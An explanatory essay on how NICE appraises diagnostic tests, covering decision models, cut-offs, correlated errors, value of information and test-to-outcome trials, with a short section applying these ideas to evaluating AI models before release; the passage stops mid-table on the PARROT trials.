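# Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests as a model for judging what AI evaluation is worth to society

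## How health systems decide whether a test is worth paying for

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal judgement of whether a drug, device or test is worth its cost to a health system. In many countries with publicly funded care, an official agency makes that judgement. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to pay for. NICE is best known for its decisions on medicines, but it also appraises diagnostic tests, including blood tests, scans, endoscopy and software that reads medical images. Tests need somewhat different methods from medicines because very few tests treat the patient.

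### What a test result is worth

According to NICE's *Diagnostics Assessment Programme manual* (2011), the most important difference between evaluating a test and evaluating a treatment is that a test has few direct outcomes. Most of what matters to the patient follows from treatments that doctors start or withhold because of the result. A blood test, for example, usually leaves the patient no better off until a doctor does something different because of it.

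Most of a test's outcomes come later, but some effects are direct. A doctor who finds a growth during an endoscopy can sometimes remove it on the spot. Some scans expose people to radiation, and an endoscope can perforate the gut. Patients may also benefit simply from knowing the result, which NICE (2025) allows for in its current manual for tests and devices.

The same scan can help or harm patients, depending on what it finds and how doctors respond. Suppose a new scan finds a certain tumour two months sooner than the old one. If surgeons operate two months sooner and more patients survive, the scan has done good. If the tumour grows so slowly that two months make no difference, the scan has achieved almost nothing, even if its images are sharp. If the scan also shows small growths that would never have caused trouble, and surgeons remove those too, patients may end up worse off. A negative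 result can also be valuable, because it spares the patient further tests and treatment for a disease they do not have.

A test's worth also depends on where it is used in the sequence of care, because doctors often combine several tests and already know something from the earlier ones. It is often unclear where a new test fits best, and NICE then has to evaluate it at several points in the sequence.

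NICE noted in 2011 that studies of tests very rarely follow patients through to a final outcome, and in 2025 it still described clinical trials of tests as unusual. When no trial follows patients from test to outcome, NICE's assessors combine separate studies of accuracy, treatment decisions and treatment effects in one model. This method is known as linked evidence.

### From accuracy to value for money

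In a hypothetical example, hospital doctors test 1,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have, so the prevalence is 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. At 90% sensitivity, it flags 90 of the 100. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. At 80% specificity, it clears 720 of the other 900 and gives 180 a false alarm. In total, 270 people test positive, and only a third of them have the disease.

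In family doctors' surgeries, where the prevalence is 1%, the same test flags 9 of the 10 patients in every 1,000 who are ill and 198 of the 990 who are not, so only about one positive result in 23 is right. NICE does not use "accuracy" in the ordinary statistical sense, the proportion of all results that are correct, partly because that proportion changes with prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a useless test that cleared everybody would be 99% accurate. The proportion also does not show which kind of error the test makes.

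Missed cases and false alarms cause different kinds of harm, so an agency needs a common unit to weigh them against each other. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year of life in full health. Two years at half of full health also equal one QALY.

Suppose that using a new test instead of the old one costs the NHS an extra £300,000 per 1,000 patients, including follow-up and treatment, and that those patients gain 20 QALYs in total. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs, which here is £15,000 per QALY. Agencies normally reject options that cost more per QALY than a set threshold. If the threshold is £20,000, the new test passes. Net benefit is the health gained, valued in money at the threshold, minus the extra cost, which here is 20 × £20,000 − £300,000 = £100,000.

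In symbols, with ΔC for the extra cost, ΔQ for the extra QALYs and λ for the threshold:

ICER = ΔC / ΔQ

Net benefit = λ × ΔQ − ΔC

When the new option brings more health, the two measures lead to the same decision, because net benefit is positive exactly when the ICER is below λ. Net benefit is easier to read when an option is cheaper and slightly worse, because the ICER rule then reverses and a figure above λ favours the option. For example, a simpler test that saves £400,000 and loses 10 QALYs has an ICER of £40,000, which means the NHS saves £40,000 for each QALY it gives up. With λ at £20,000, the test's net benefit is £200,000, and a positive value still favours the test.

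Every Δ in these formulas is a difference from the comparator, meaning what would happen without the test under appraisal. The comparator may be an older test, or a doctor's judgement with no test at all. The choice of comparator can greatly affect the result, since almost any test looks good next to one that no competent hospital still uses.

### Six levels of efficacy

*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991), by Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury, sets out six levels for judging an imaging test. Level 1 is the technical quality of the image. Level 2 is diagnostic accuracy, including sensitivity and specificity. Level 3 is whether the information changes the doctor's thinking about the diagnosis, level 4 is whether it changes the plan for managing the patient, and level 5 is whether it changes the patient's outcome. Level 6 is the costs and benefits to society. Efficacy at each level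 is necessary for efficacy at higher levels but does not guarantee it. If a scan changes no treatment plans, it cannot improve outcomes through treatment. Even if it changes many, outcomes may not improve, because the new plans may be no better than the old ones.

The sixth level, societal efficacy, is whether using the test is worth its costs to society. Levels 1 to 5 concern the image, the doctor and the patient being tested. Level 6 adds people who never take the test: patients waiting for the same scanner or surgeon, patients whose own treatment the NHS could have bought with the money, and whoever pays for the health service. If the invented test's extra cost rose from £300,000 to £900,000, its patients would still gain 20 QALYs and nothing would change at levels 1 to 5. But the ICER would be £45,000, and an agency with a threshold of £20,000 would normally refuse to pay.

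In this scheme, success at the lower levels is necessary only in the sense that a test has to work there. It does not have to beat its comparator. A new blood test that is exactly as accurate as the old one and costs half as much is no improvement at levels 2 to 5, but it still benefits society.

### How NICE appraises tests

In 2010 NICE set up the Diagnostics Assessment Programme for tests that might improve health but would probably raise the NHS's costs. Tests that offered similar health benefits for less money, or greater benefits for the same money, were more likely to go to a sister scheme, the Medical Technologies Evaluation Programme. The diagnostics programme therefore got the harder cases, which required a judgement about whether the extra health justified the extra spending. The UK National Screening Committee handled population screening, which was outside the programme's remit.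 NICE could assess a test for selecting patients for a new drug as part of its technology appraisal of that drug.

The programme separated analysis from decision-making. NICE's own staff wrote the scope, which defined the patients, test, comparators, care pathway and outcomes to consider. An External Assessment Group, an independent academic team, then reviewed the clinical and economic research and normally built one or more models of costs and health. The Diagnostics Advisory Committee made the decision. In 2011, NICE described the committee as having 22 standing members, including clinicians, lay people, experts in regulation and evaluation, and people who had commissioned NHS services or had experience of the diagnostics industry. Specialists in the disease or the test joined for a single topic, which took about ten months, and had the same say in the decision as the standing members.

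Manufacturers supplied data and could attend the meetings to correct factual errors and answer questions. They and other registered stakeholders could usually get a working copy of the assessment group's model to check its reliability. The committee published draft recommendations, took public comments and then settled the final text.

On 14 July 2025 NICE published the manual of a new HealthTech programme, which merged the diagnostics programme with the Medical Technologies Evaluation Programme and a third that dealt with surgical and similar procedures. The division of labour between assessors and committee survived the merger. For a technology that might go into routine use, NICE now has four possible answers:

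- The NHS can use it.
- The NHS can use it for a fixed period while the companies arrange further studies.
- It needs more research first, and the NHS's core budget will not pay for it in the meantime.
- The NHS should not use it.

The committee may also want stronger evidence when a technology would use a lot of NHS resources, so it can recommend a cheap test for a rare disease on weaker studies than it would need for an expensive scan offered to half the population.

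NICE's draft guidance of October 2026 is a recent example of the second answer. According to National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use*, NICE proposed that hospitals should have access to five AI tools that help radiologists find prostate cancer on MRI scans. The NHS would use the tools for two years while researchers gathered the missing evidence.

### The threshold and the care it displaces

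For about two decades, NICE's standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Under its rules for tests and devices, an ICER below £20,000 generally counts as cost effective. Above that, the committee looks more closely at how certain the estimate is, at benefits the model has missed and at health inequalities. It needs a stronger case as the ICER rises, particularly beyond £30,000. Committees' past decisions show how closely they keep to the threshold in practice.

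In early April 2026, NICE (2026) announced that the cost-effectiveness threshold for technology appraisals, which deal mainly with medicines, had risen to a range of £25,000 to £35,000. According to NICE, no government had changed the core threshold since the agency was created 26 years earlier, and the new range should let it approve three to five more medicines a year. The Office of Health Economics, in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, traces the rise to a December 2025 trade deal in which the UK agreed to spend more on medicines and the United States agreed not to charge tariffs on British pharmaceutical exports.

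Most tests have stayed on the old threshold range. NICE proposed to apply the increase to all its guidance, and OHE likewise argued that one threshold should cover devices and digital tools as well as medicines, but the decision is the government's. In *Medical Treatments*, a written parliamentary answer of 23 April, the health minister Merron (2026) said only that the government was "actively considering" extending the increase to the HealthTech programme. According to the minutes of NICE's *Public Board Meeting* (2026) of 19 May, ministers' new power to set the threshold covers only technology appraisals and guidance on treatments for very rare diseases. The government does not appear to have extended the increase to HealthTech guidance.

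A few tests qualify for the higher range by another route, the National HealthTech Access Programme. Under it, NICE now puts a small number of high-impact technologies through technology appraisal, with funding across the whole health service. The first topics are capsule sponge tests for oesophageal cancer and AI tools for identifying prostate and breast cancer. Two AI products for prostate cancer can therefore be judged against thresholds £5,000 apart, depending on which programme they went through, and it is hard to see a medical reason for the difference.

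NICE has a threshold because the NHS has a limited budget. As NICE put it when explaining the change, any recommendation displaces money that could have paid for care elsewhere in the service. Economists call the health that other patients lose as a result the opportunity cost, and the threshold represents it. If the NHS could produce one QALY elsewhere for £20,000, then a test that needs £25,000 to produce a QALY lowers the nation's total health, even though every patient who takes it may gain. The patients who lose can't be identified, and no charity represents them at the committee's meetings.

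The official range may not reflect the care that a new test displaces. Health economists estimate that the NHS spends about £13,000 to produce one more QALY, well below the bottom of both the old range and the new one. At that rate, the invented test's extra £300,000 would have bought about 23 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, but the test delivers only 20. The population would therefore lose about 3 QALYs for every 1,000 patients tested, even though the test's ICER of £15,000 looks comfortably low.

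Respondents to the government's consultation on the change raised the same worry about a net loss of health. In reply, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) treats the threshold as a public policy decision about how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments. NICE's chief executive told a UK parliamentary committee in 2026 that a higher threshold gives more people access to important medicines and raises total NHS spending on medicines, and described the extra spending as an intended effect of the trade deal. Both positions are coherent, but they make the threshold both an estimate of the health lost elsewhere and a statement of what ministers are willing to pay. A product that passes may therefore cost no more than ministers are willing to pay and still cause a net loss of health.

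### Whose costs count

NICE requires a standard set of methods, the reference case, so that committees can compare one appraisal with another. The reference case includes only costs to the NHS and publicly funded social care, a much narrower scope than the "society" of Fryback and Thornbury's sixth level. If an earlier diagnosis keeps a bus driver at work for an extra year, the standard analysis includes the hospital treatment avoided and the driver's better health, but leaves out the wages and the employer's costs. Respondents to a NICE consultation complained about this and wanted the analysis to include productivity gains from earlier diagnosis, and the travel costs that patients and carers save when a test is available close to home.

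Sweden includes wider social effects in its assessments. A parliamentary question in February 2026 listed it with Germany and Norway among the countries that had decided to do so. Merron replied that NICE had examined in 2022 whether to broaden its own perspective. NICE's standard analysis has stayed narrow, and in 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care declined to take a power to widen it, saying that NICE should choose its methods independently of ministers.

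The narrow view is defensible. A health service's budget is for health, and counting earnings favours patients who have jobs over those who are retired or too ill to work. NICE's committees also have some freedom to consider wider social effects when they deliberate, although those effects do not enter the ICER. Even so, a test with large benefits outside health care can be rejected in England but approved in Sweden on the same clinical evidence.

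### The same questions for AI evaluation

An AI evaluation regime consists of a set of tests on an AI model, the rule for acting on the results, and the bodies that apply it. For example, a developer might test a new model before release for its ability to help someone break into computer networks. Under company policy, the developer might hold back a model that scores above a certain level until engineers have added safeguards, and an outside institute might repeat the tests. The model is in the patient's position here, unlike in the prostate cancer guidance, where AI is the test and the patient is a person.

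The definition of an evaluation regime should include the rule for acting on results, for the same reason that the appraisal of a scan includes the treatment that follows. A score for a model's hacking ability protects people only if it leads someone to delay the release, restrict access or repair the model. If the developer would have done those things anyway, the regime adds costs without adding protection.

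A committee assessing AI evaluation would have to decide early whose costs count. When the NHS buys a test, the standard analysis assigns most of the cost to the NHS budget, and NHS patients get the health benefits. With an AI evaluation regime, the developer or a government pays for the testing, customers wait if the release is delayed, and the people who avoid harm may have no connection to the payer or the customers. The committee would almost certainly have to start from a societal perspective, which NICE's reference case does not use.

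Suppose a committee like NICE's had to approve or reject an AI evaluation regime, with an assessment group to gather the evidence. What would it ask, and does anyone have the figures to answer?

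## Decision models that turn test accuracy into health and cost

For a medical test, the assessment group would normally start with a decision model. This calculation follows imaginary patients through the test and whatever doctors do next, often until death, and adds up the costs and QALYs. The model usually uses linked evidence, so an error in any source affects the final figure.

### The calculation in one line

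The simplest model is a decision tree, which splits patients into branches and averages the costs and health outcomes at the ends. Snowsill's *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of diagnostic tests* recommends splitting patients first by whether they truly have the disease and then by test result. Doctors couldn't sort real patients in that order, but it makes the calculation easier because what happens to a patient depends on the disease as well as the result. The tree has four ends: ill and flagged, ill and missed, healthy and flagged, and healthy and cleared.

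Suppose that doctors treat everyone the test flags and nobody else, and that without the test they would treat nobody. Then the missed and the cleared patients fare exactly as they would have done anyway, apart from the cost of testing them, and only the two flagged groups matter. The net benefit per person tested is:

Net benefit = p·Se·B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)·H − c

Here p is the prevalence, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and c is the cost of the test. B is the net benefit of treating a true case, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not have the disease. Both are in pounds and already include the cost of treatment. The formula can also apply to an AI evaluation regime, because the thing tested does not have to be a patient.

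Take an invented blood test for a disease that 10% of the people tested have. Treatment costs £2,000. It gains a true case 0.6 QALY and costs a healthy person 0.05 QALY through side effects. With the threshold at £20,000 per QALY, B is 0.6 × £20,000 − £2,000 = £10,000, and H is 0.05 × £20,000 + £2,000 = £3,000. The test costs £100, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Per person tested, that gives:

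0.10 × 0.9 × £10,000 − 0.90 × 0.2 × £3,000 − £100 = £900 − £540 − £100 = £260

Each person tested gains 0.045 QALY on average at an extra cost of £640, so the ICER is about £14,200 per QALY. A committee would probably approve the test on these figures.

### Scope and comparators

The scope must state precisely what the modellers will compare. NICE wants it to specify the setting, the exact version of the test, the possible cut-offs and any other tests used alongside it. The comparators are the tests that doctors most often use or that NICE already recommends. NICE also accepts "no activity" where the health service currently does nothing. Modellers can have many options to compare, such as the 32 clinically feasible combinations of tests in one analysis of prostate cancer.

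Without a test, doctors could treat nobody or treat everybody. For the invented disease, treating everybody would yield 0.10 × £10,000 − 0.90 × £3,000 = −£1,700 per person, which is far worse than treating nobody. Treating everybody becomes better than treating nobody once prevalence passes H/(B + H), about 23%. When nearly all the patients are ill, it is also better than using the test, because testing then mainly adds missed cases and expense.

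This matters when a clinic sees a mixture of patients. Snowsill built a small spreadsheet model in which a test looks cost-effective for the whole population but is not cost-effective in either of its two subgroups. The invented test can produce the same result. Suppose half the patients have a 4% chance of the disease, the other half have an 80% chance, and doctors can tell the groups apart from their symptoms. If doctors use one policy for everyone, testing yields an average of £3,332 per person, treating everybody yields £2,460 and treating nobody yields nothing, so testing looks best. But the best policy is to treat nobody in the first group and everybody in the second, without testing either group, which yields an average of £3,700 per person.

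A gentler or cheaper test can also mislead modellers, because doctors may offer it to people who currently go untested. The modellers must then compare the same people with and without the new test. If doctors now leave frail patients untested because those patients are likely to die of something else first, the model has to include that risk after the new test too.

### Accuracy and the reference standard

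The assessment group next looks for studies that compare the test with a reference standard, the best practical way to find out whether a patient has the disease. The reference standard might be a biopsy or months of follow-up.

NICE's 2011 manual lists a dozen kinds of bias that can make these studies misleading. If researchers recruit patients with advanced disease, the test will look more sensitive than it would among the early cases that doctors need help with. If only patients with a positive result go on to the biopsy, most of the cases the test missed are never found. In screening, an earlier diagnosis can seem to lengthen survival when patients have only known about their illness for longer.

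Combining the studies also takes more than averaging them, because laboratories use different cut-offs, and a cut-off that raises sensitivity usually lowers specificity. The two therefore have to be analysed as a pair. Shinkins, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests*, checked how well British assessments did this. They screened 480 reports published between 2009 and 2015 and found 22 on diagnostic tests that had both an economic model and a pooled analysis of accuracy. Twenty of the 22 used statistical methods that account for the link between sensitivity and specificity, compared with only two of 14 in an earlier review of reports up to 2009.

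But the teams did not always use the better statistics in their economic models. Only four of the 22 took all their accuracy figures from the pooled results. Fourteen had to fill gaps with single studies, expert opinion or assumptions, and the other four did not use the pooled results in the model. Seven of the assessments covered tests that family doctors might use, and most of those teams found little evidence from family doctors' practices. Hospital figures are a doubtful substitute, because hospital patients tend to have more severe disease, which can change a test's sensitivity and specificity.

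The reference standard can itself be wrong. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, a reference standard with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels 135 as ill, 90 correctly and 45 by mistake. A new test that makes no mistakes would flag only 90 of those 135, so its sensitivity would appear to be 67%. A worse test that repeated every mistake of the reference standard would appear to have 100% sensitivity.

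Assessors can correct for this if they know how often the reference standard errs and whether the new test tends to err on the same patients. They usually don't know whether the errors overlap, and NICE then expects them to try a range of assumptions. For conditions with no reference standard, modellers can treat the patient's true state as a hidden quantity and infer it statistically from several imperfect tests. Snowsill also describes a proposal to leave the true disease state out of the model and work only from test results and treatments. This is sound if a trial has followed patients from the test to their outcomes. Without such a trial, Snowsill points out, it conflicts with good modelling practice.

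### Choosing the cut-off

Many tests produce a number, such as the concentration of a protein in the blood, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as positive. Suppose the laboratory raises the cut-off for the invented test. Sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and specificity rises from 0.8 to 0.9. For every 1,000 people tested, the two versions compare like this:

| | Lower cut-off (Se 0.9, Sp 0.8) | Higher cut-off (Se 0.8, Sp 0.9) |
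| --- | --- | --- |
| True cases treated | 90 | 80 |
| True cases missed | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy people treated | 180 | 90 |
| QALYs gained | 45 | 43.5 |
| Extra cost | £640,000 | £440,000 |
| ICER against treating nobody | about £14,200 | about £10,100 |
| Net benefit per person | £260 | £430 |

The less sensitive cut-off is better. It misses ten more cases, which costs £100 per person tested, but it spares 90 healthy people unnecessary treatment, which is worth £270.

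The lower cut-off had looked acceptable at £14,200 per QALY because it was compared with treating nobody, which was easy to improve on. Compared with the higher cut-off, it gains 1.5 more QALYs for another £200,000, or about £133,000 per QALY, which no committee applying its usual threshold would pay. Assessors should therefore compare each option with the next best one.

Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile if sensitivity rises by more than (1 − p)H / (pB) percentage points for each percentage point of specificity lost. For the invented test, the required gain is 2.7 points, but the lower cut-off adds only one. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, the required gain falls to 0.7 points, so the lower cut-off becomes the better choice. The same laboratory machine may therefore need different cut-offs for different clinics.

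Snowsill applies the same reasoning to fetal fibronectin, a protein that helps doctors judge whether a woman is in early labour. A British assessment had considered cut-offs of 10, 50, 200 and 500 nanograms per millilitre. Snowsill fitted smooth curves for sensitivity and specificity and put the best cut-off at 98.5. But the weights in the accepted manuscript, about 1,340 on sensitivity and 1,040 on specificity, give a best cut-off near 55. Swapping the two weights gives 98.5, so they were probably transposed. The discrepancy does no harm in a tutorial, but it shows how much the best cut-off depends on the weight given to each kind of error, since swapping the weights almost doubles it while the curves stay the same.

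Shinkins and colleagues found seven health technology assessments that pooled published results for a fully numerical test, and only two gave doctors clear advice on which cut-off to use. Researchers often publish accuracy at a single cut-off, so reviewers can't compare the alternatives. A team studying heart failure instead obtained the original patient records from nine studies, which let them calculate accuracy at any cut-off and pick the most cost-effective one.

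### When the second test repeats the first one's mistakes

Doctors often confirm a positive result with a second test. This removes some false alarms, but the second test also wrongly clears some people who have the condition. Doctors can instead retest people with negative results, which catches missed cases but adds false alarms. NICE notes that a single testing sequence cannot reduce both kinds of error.

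The value of adding a second test depends on whether it errs on the same patients as the first. At the lower cut-off, everyone who tests positive could be given a second £100 test with the same sensitivity and specificity. If the two tests' errors are independent, the sequence finds 81% of true cases and flags only 4% of healthy people. Its net benefit is £575, higher than that of a single test at either cut-off. If the second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, no patient's result changes, and the net benefit is £233, the original £260 minus the cost of the extra tests. The second test's published accuracy is the same in both cases.

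Snowsill simulated a less extreme version, in which a person has the disease if two quantities measured in the body add up to more than a certain amount. Tests 1 and 2 both measure the first quantity, with different cut-offs, and test 3 measures the second. Test 2 clears 66% of all healthy people, so a modeller who assumed independence would expect it to clear about two-thirds of test 1's false positives, but it clears only 0.6% of them. Test 3 clears 86% of all healthy people but 98% of test 1's false positives. Assuming independence therefore greatly overstates how well test 2 works in combination with test 1, and understates how well test 3 does.

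Modellers still assume that tests are independent. In the review by Shinkins and colleagues, 16 of the 22 assessments modelled combinations of tests. Most of those teams either assumed independence or did not discuss it, and two checked what would happen if the assumption were wrong. Three years later, in *Health Economic Decision Tree Models of Diagnostics for Dummies*, Rautenberg, Gerritsen and Downes (2020) described two critical errors that persist in such models: assuming independence and leaving test accuracy out of the tree.

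This is understandable, because researchers can measure the correlation only by giving both tests and the reference standard to the same patients, and few do. NICE advises modelling several degrees of correlation. That takes an assessor very little work, and in the invented example it would have revealed a difference of £342 per person.

### What clinicians do with the result

So far we have assumed that doctors treat every patient with a positive result and nobody else. In real clinics, treatment doesn't follow test results so closely. Australia's guidelines for assessors divide the link between result and treatment into three parts: whether the result changes what the doctor thinks, what the doctor recommends, and what the patient receives. A positive result can fail to lead to treatment at any of these steps.

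The most direct evidence comes from studies that record doctors' decisions before and after a test becomes available. NICE describes such studies as rare, especially for a new test, so assessors usually ask specialists what they would do. The specialists may well describe good practice, which is not necessarily what happens in a busy emergency department at night.

Models of the troponin test show what modellers assume happens after a test result. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and hospitals measure it in people with chest pain to check for a heart attack. Health economists who reviewed the published cost-effectiveness models found four distinct ones, from the UK, the Netherlands and Canada. All four teams had assumed that every patient who tested positive got the treatment and every patient who tested negative went home.

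The reviewers chose troponin because it is a well-established test with well-documented treatments, so modellers of newer tests probably have less evidence to use. The other links were weak too. The Dutch team assumed that every patient with a positive result would have a procedure to open the blocked artery, and took the death rates from American hospitals. Two teams estimated what happened to missed patients from an American study of people whom hospitals had sent home during a heart attack. The study's data came from 1993, and one of the models that used it appeared in 2015. Three teams varied the assumed outcomes, chiefly death rates, and the results changed significantly each time.

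Assuming that everyone who tests positive gets treated also affects the result for the invented test. If only a random 60% of them are treated, the net benefit of the higher cut-off falls from £430 to £218. If fewer than about 19% are treated, the test is not worth its £100 cost. Doctors may also order further tests before they believe a negative result, or take a preliminary result as final, and patients get lost between departments. Snowsill notes that models could include all of this but rarely do.

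### Treatment effects, lifetime costs and the reference case

Most of the work in a full model is estimating B and H. Modellers estimate B, the benefit of treating a true case, from randomised trials of the treatment, preferably several combined in a systematic review. But those trials enrolled patients diagnosed with older tests. A more sensitive test finds extra patients, often with milder disease, who may gain less from the same treatment.

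Trials also end long before most patients die. If the disease can kill, the model normally has to cover patients' whole lifetimes, and many modellers use a Markov model. It moves a group of imaginary patients between states such as well, ill and dead, year by year, with a fixed or changing probability for each move. NICE wants to see several assumptions about what happens after the trial data run out, including the pessimistic one that the treatment brings no further benefit. When minutes matter, as in stroke, a decision tree with fixed outcomes is too crude. To assess ambulances that carry a brain scanner, economists would probably simulate each patient's journey and the time each step takes.

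There is even less evidence on the effects of wrong results. According to NICE, studies very rarely report what a false positive or a false negative does to a patient, so assessors often have to rely on clinical judgement. Modellers commonly assume that doctors soon notice a false positive and that the patient suffers no lasting harm. Most of the troponin models were built on this assumption, though the Dutch one included the risk of the unnecessary procedure. Snowsill thinks modellers should question the assumption when the disease is rare and false positives are numerous, when the treatment is risky, or when the patient's symptoms come from another illness that gets worse in the meantime. In the invented example, ignoring the 0.05 QALY that a healthy person loses would raise the lower cut-off from £260 to £440.

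Side effects of the test can affect everyone who takes it, so they belong with c. If one person in 1,000 suffered a perforated gut and lost 2 QALYs, that would add £40 to the effective cost of each test at the £20,000 threshold. Pain and discomfort count for very little by this method because they are short. Snowsill considers an hour-long test that patients would rate as worse than being dead, at −0.865 on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. The loss is 1.865 divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 0.0002 QALY, though the article prints 0.00032. At the same threshold, 0.0002 QALY is worth roughly £4, and many people would pay much more than that to avoid such an hour. Snowsill suggests showing committees what patients would pay alongside the QALY result.

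With this many choices to make, two honest teams could reach very different answers about the same test. The reference case exists to limit that. Besides restricting costs to the NHS and social care, NICE prescribes how to measure health and how to treat the future:

- Patients describe their own health, normally on a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Researchers have asked members of the public how they would value each possible set of answers, and those values turn the answers into QALYs.
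- Costs and QALYs both lose 3.5% of their value for each year of delay, so a QALY gained in 20 years counts for about half a QALY today.
- If a treatment keeps someone alive for longer, the extra years bring in the cost of treating the same disease, and the cost of unrelated illnesses stays out.
- When a hospital needs a new machine, the model normally includes its cost, averaged over the number of patients likely to use it.

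NICE allows analyses that depart from the reference case if assessors present them separately and give their reasons. The discount rate deserves more attention than it gets, because a high rate counts against tests whose costs come at once and whose benefits come late. This is common, since doctors often use tests to find a disease years before it would become most severe. In some cases where a treatment restores people to near-full health for a very long time, the committee may consider a rate of 1.5%, which makes a QALY gained in 20 years' time worth about 0.74 of a QALY today.

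### Uncertainty and the value of finding out

Every input is an estimate, so modellers rerun the calculation with other values. The easiest check is to change one input at a time and find the point where the decision changes, which NICE calls a switching value. For the higher cut-off of the invented test, the decision changes if prevalence is below about 4.8%, or if a true case gains less than about 0.33 QALY from treatment. A committee can discuss figures like these because its members can often judge whether prevalence might be under 5%, even if they don't know whether it is 9% or 11%.

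Several inputs can be wrong at once, so modellers use probabilistic analysis. They give each input a range of plausible values, draw one value at random from each range, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the test has a positive net benefit shows how secure the decision is. Modellers need separate scenarios to examine doubts about the model's structure, such as whether doctors will act on the result, because every run assumes the same structure.

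The next question is whether to pay for more research before deciding. Suppose the prevalence is equally likely to be 10% or 4%. At 10%, the higher cut-off yields £430 per person. At 4%, it yields 0.04 × 0.8 × £10,000 − 0.96 × 0.1 × £3,000 − £100 = −£68. If the committee has to decide now, it should approve the test, because these two values average £181 and treating nobody yields zero.

If the committee could learn the true prevalence first, it would approve the test at 10% and get £430, or reject it at 4% and get zero. The average is £215, so knowing the prevalence is worth £215 − £181 = £34 per person tested. This is the value of information, the expected gain from learning more before deciding.

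At £34 per patient, removing the uncertainty would be worth £680,000 a year for 20,000 patients a year. A survey of how many patients with these symptoms have the disease would probably cost less than that. But £680,000 is an upper limit, because real research reduces uncertainty without removing it, and patients may lose out while they wait. If only 500 people a year took the test, the same knowledge would be worth £17,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of the survey.

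Information has value only if it could change the decision. If the two possible prevalences had been 10% and 6%, the test would have yielded £430 or £98. The committee would have approved it in both cases, so learning the prevalence would have been worth nothing, however uncertain everyone felt about it. NICE's 2011 manual says that formal value-of-information methods may help to set research priorities. They are most useful for stopping studies that interest researchers but don't bear on any decision.

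### What the models cannot show

A value-of-information calculation covers only the uncertainties that somebody has put into the model, and the model's other results are limited in the same way. If a new test makes doctors careless about examining patients, or makes anxious patients come back for more tests, a model that omits those effects won't show them, even if it runs thousands of times. NICE asks assessors to list the effects they know they have left out and to describe how large these might be, but that list can't include effects nobody has thought of.

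A decision model also cannot show whether its assumed links between test accuracy and health are correct. It can combine an excellent accuracy study with an excellent treatment trial and still be wrong if the patients in the two studies were different or doctors ignored the test result. Shinkins and colleagues found little evidence for checking these links. Of the 22 assessments, 15 reported something about what happened to patients after the test, and only three had enough studies to pool.

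The usual defence of models is that a committee without a written model still relies on an unwritten one, and this seems right. Someone who argues that doctors should use the more sensitive version of a test because it misses fewer cases has set H, the harm to healthy people, to zero. With H at zero, the lower cut-off of the invented test does look better, at £800 against £700. When H is included, it is worse by £170. Yang, Abel and colleagues, in *Use of decision modelling in economic evaluations of diagnostic tests*, call modelling a "comprehensive and transparent" way to evaluate tests. "Comprehensive" is generous, because teams often leave out correlated errors and doctors' behaviour, but "transparent" is fair. Outsiders could see that four teams had made the same convenient assumption about troponin because each team had to state it.

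NICE takes a similar view. Its current manual accepts that models of tests may need strong assumptions, and lets the committee rely on them if the assessors have stated them clearly. The 2011 manual said the committee would still favour a test supported by good clinical data over one that depended largely on theoretical modelling.

Stated assumptions can still be wrong, and a precise figure such as £430 can make people forget how much of it rests on opinion. To check the assumptions properly, researchers have to follow patients from the test to their outcomes. Snowsill considers the case where accuracy studies show that a new test has better sensitivity and specificity than the old one, but a trial finds that patients are no better off. Snowsill reports that health technology assessment agencies had issued no guidance on what to do when this happens.

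## Randomised trials that follow patients from test to outcome

A randomised trial can check a chain of modelling assumptions at once. Researchers randomly assign patients to different testing strategies, let doctors decide on treatment, and record the patients' outcomes. If doctors ignore the results, or if the extra cases that a sensitive test finds never needed treatment, the outcomes will reflect that even if no modeller thought of it.

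In its 2011 manual, NICE describes such trials as the best way to establish how well a test works, and notes that a good one can make complex modelling unnecessary. It also calls them "expensive and rarely done". Much of the expense comes from the number of patients required. Suppose a treatment cuts the rate of complications from 30% to 20%. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients needs about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If doctors instead give the treatment only after a new test, and the test changes the care of one patient in ten, the other nine get the same care in both groups. The overall rate then falls only from 30% to 29%, and the trial needs about 33,000 people in each group for the same chance of detecting the difference.

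### Hospitals that switch in random order

Some tests change the routine of a whole department, and doctors can't easily follow the new routine for one patient and forget it for the next. Researchers can then randomise hospitals instead of patients. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts with usual care, and all of them switch to the new test one after another in random order. Hospitals are more willing to join because they all get the test in the end.

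The drawback is that most of the untested patients come early in the trial and most of the tested ones come late. Other changes over that period get mixed up with the effect of the test, so statisticians have to adjust for calendar time.

### Two trials of the same blood test

Pre-eclampsia is a complication of pregnancy that usually involves high blood pressure and protein in the urine. It can cause fits, strokes and organ failure in the mother, and the only cure is to deliver the baby. The early signs are ambiguous, so women with suspected pre-eclampsia often spend days under observation. Placental growth factor (PlGF), a protein in the mother's blood, tends to be low in women who have the condition. In an earlier accuracy study, 96% of women with pre-eclampsia that required delivery within 14 days had a low level.

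Two teams then tested whether knowing the PlGF level helped. *Placental growth factor testing to assess women with suspected pre-eclampsia* (Duhig, Myers and colleagues, 2019) reports PARROT, a stepped-wedge trial in British maternity units. Before a unit began using the results, its staff took the blood sample but the machine did not display the result. *Placental growth factor in assessment of women with suspected pre-eclampsia* (Hayes-Ryan, Khashan and colleagues, 2021) reports PARROT Ireland, which used the same design and make of test, except that women in the control phase had no PlGF test. Both teams gave doctors written advice on how to respond to a result but left the decisions to them.

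| | PARROT (UK) | PARROT Ireland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maternity units | 11 | 7 |
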